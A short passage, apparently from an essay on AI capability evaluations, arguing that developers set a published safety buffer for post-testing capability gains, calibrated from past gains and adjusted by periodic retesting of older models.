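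The objection applies equally to having no buffer, which assumes zero improvement after testing, the one figure the evidence clearly rules out. A developer can choose a better figure by measuring past gains on similar tasks and picking a factor that would have covered most of them, then publish it before the tests. It can retest old models with new methods once or twice a year, raising the buffer if the gains regularly exceed it and lowering it if they never come close.
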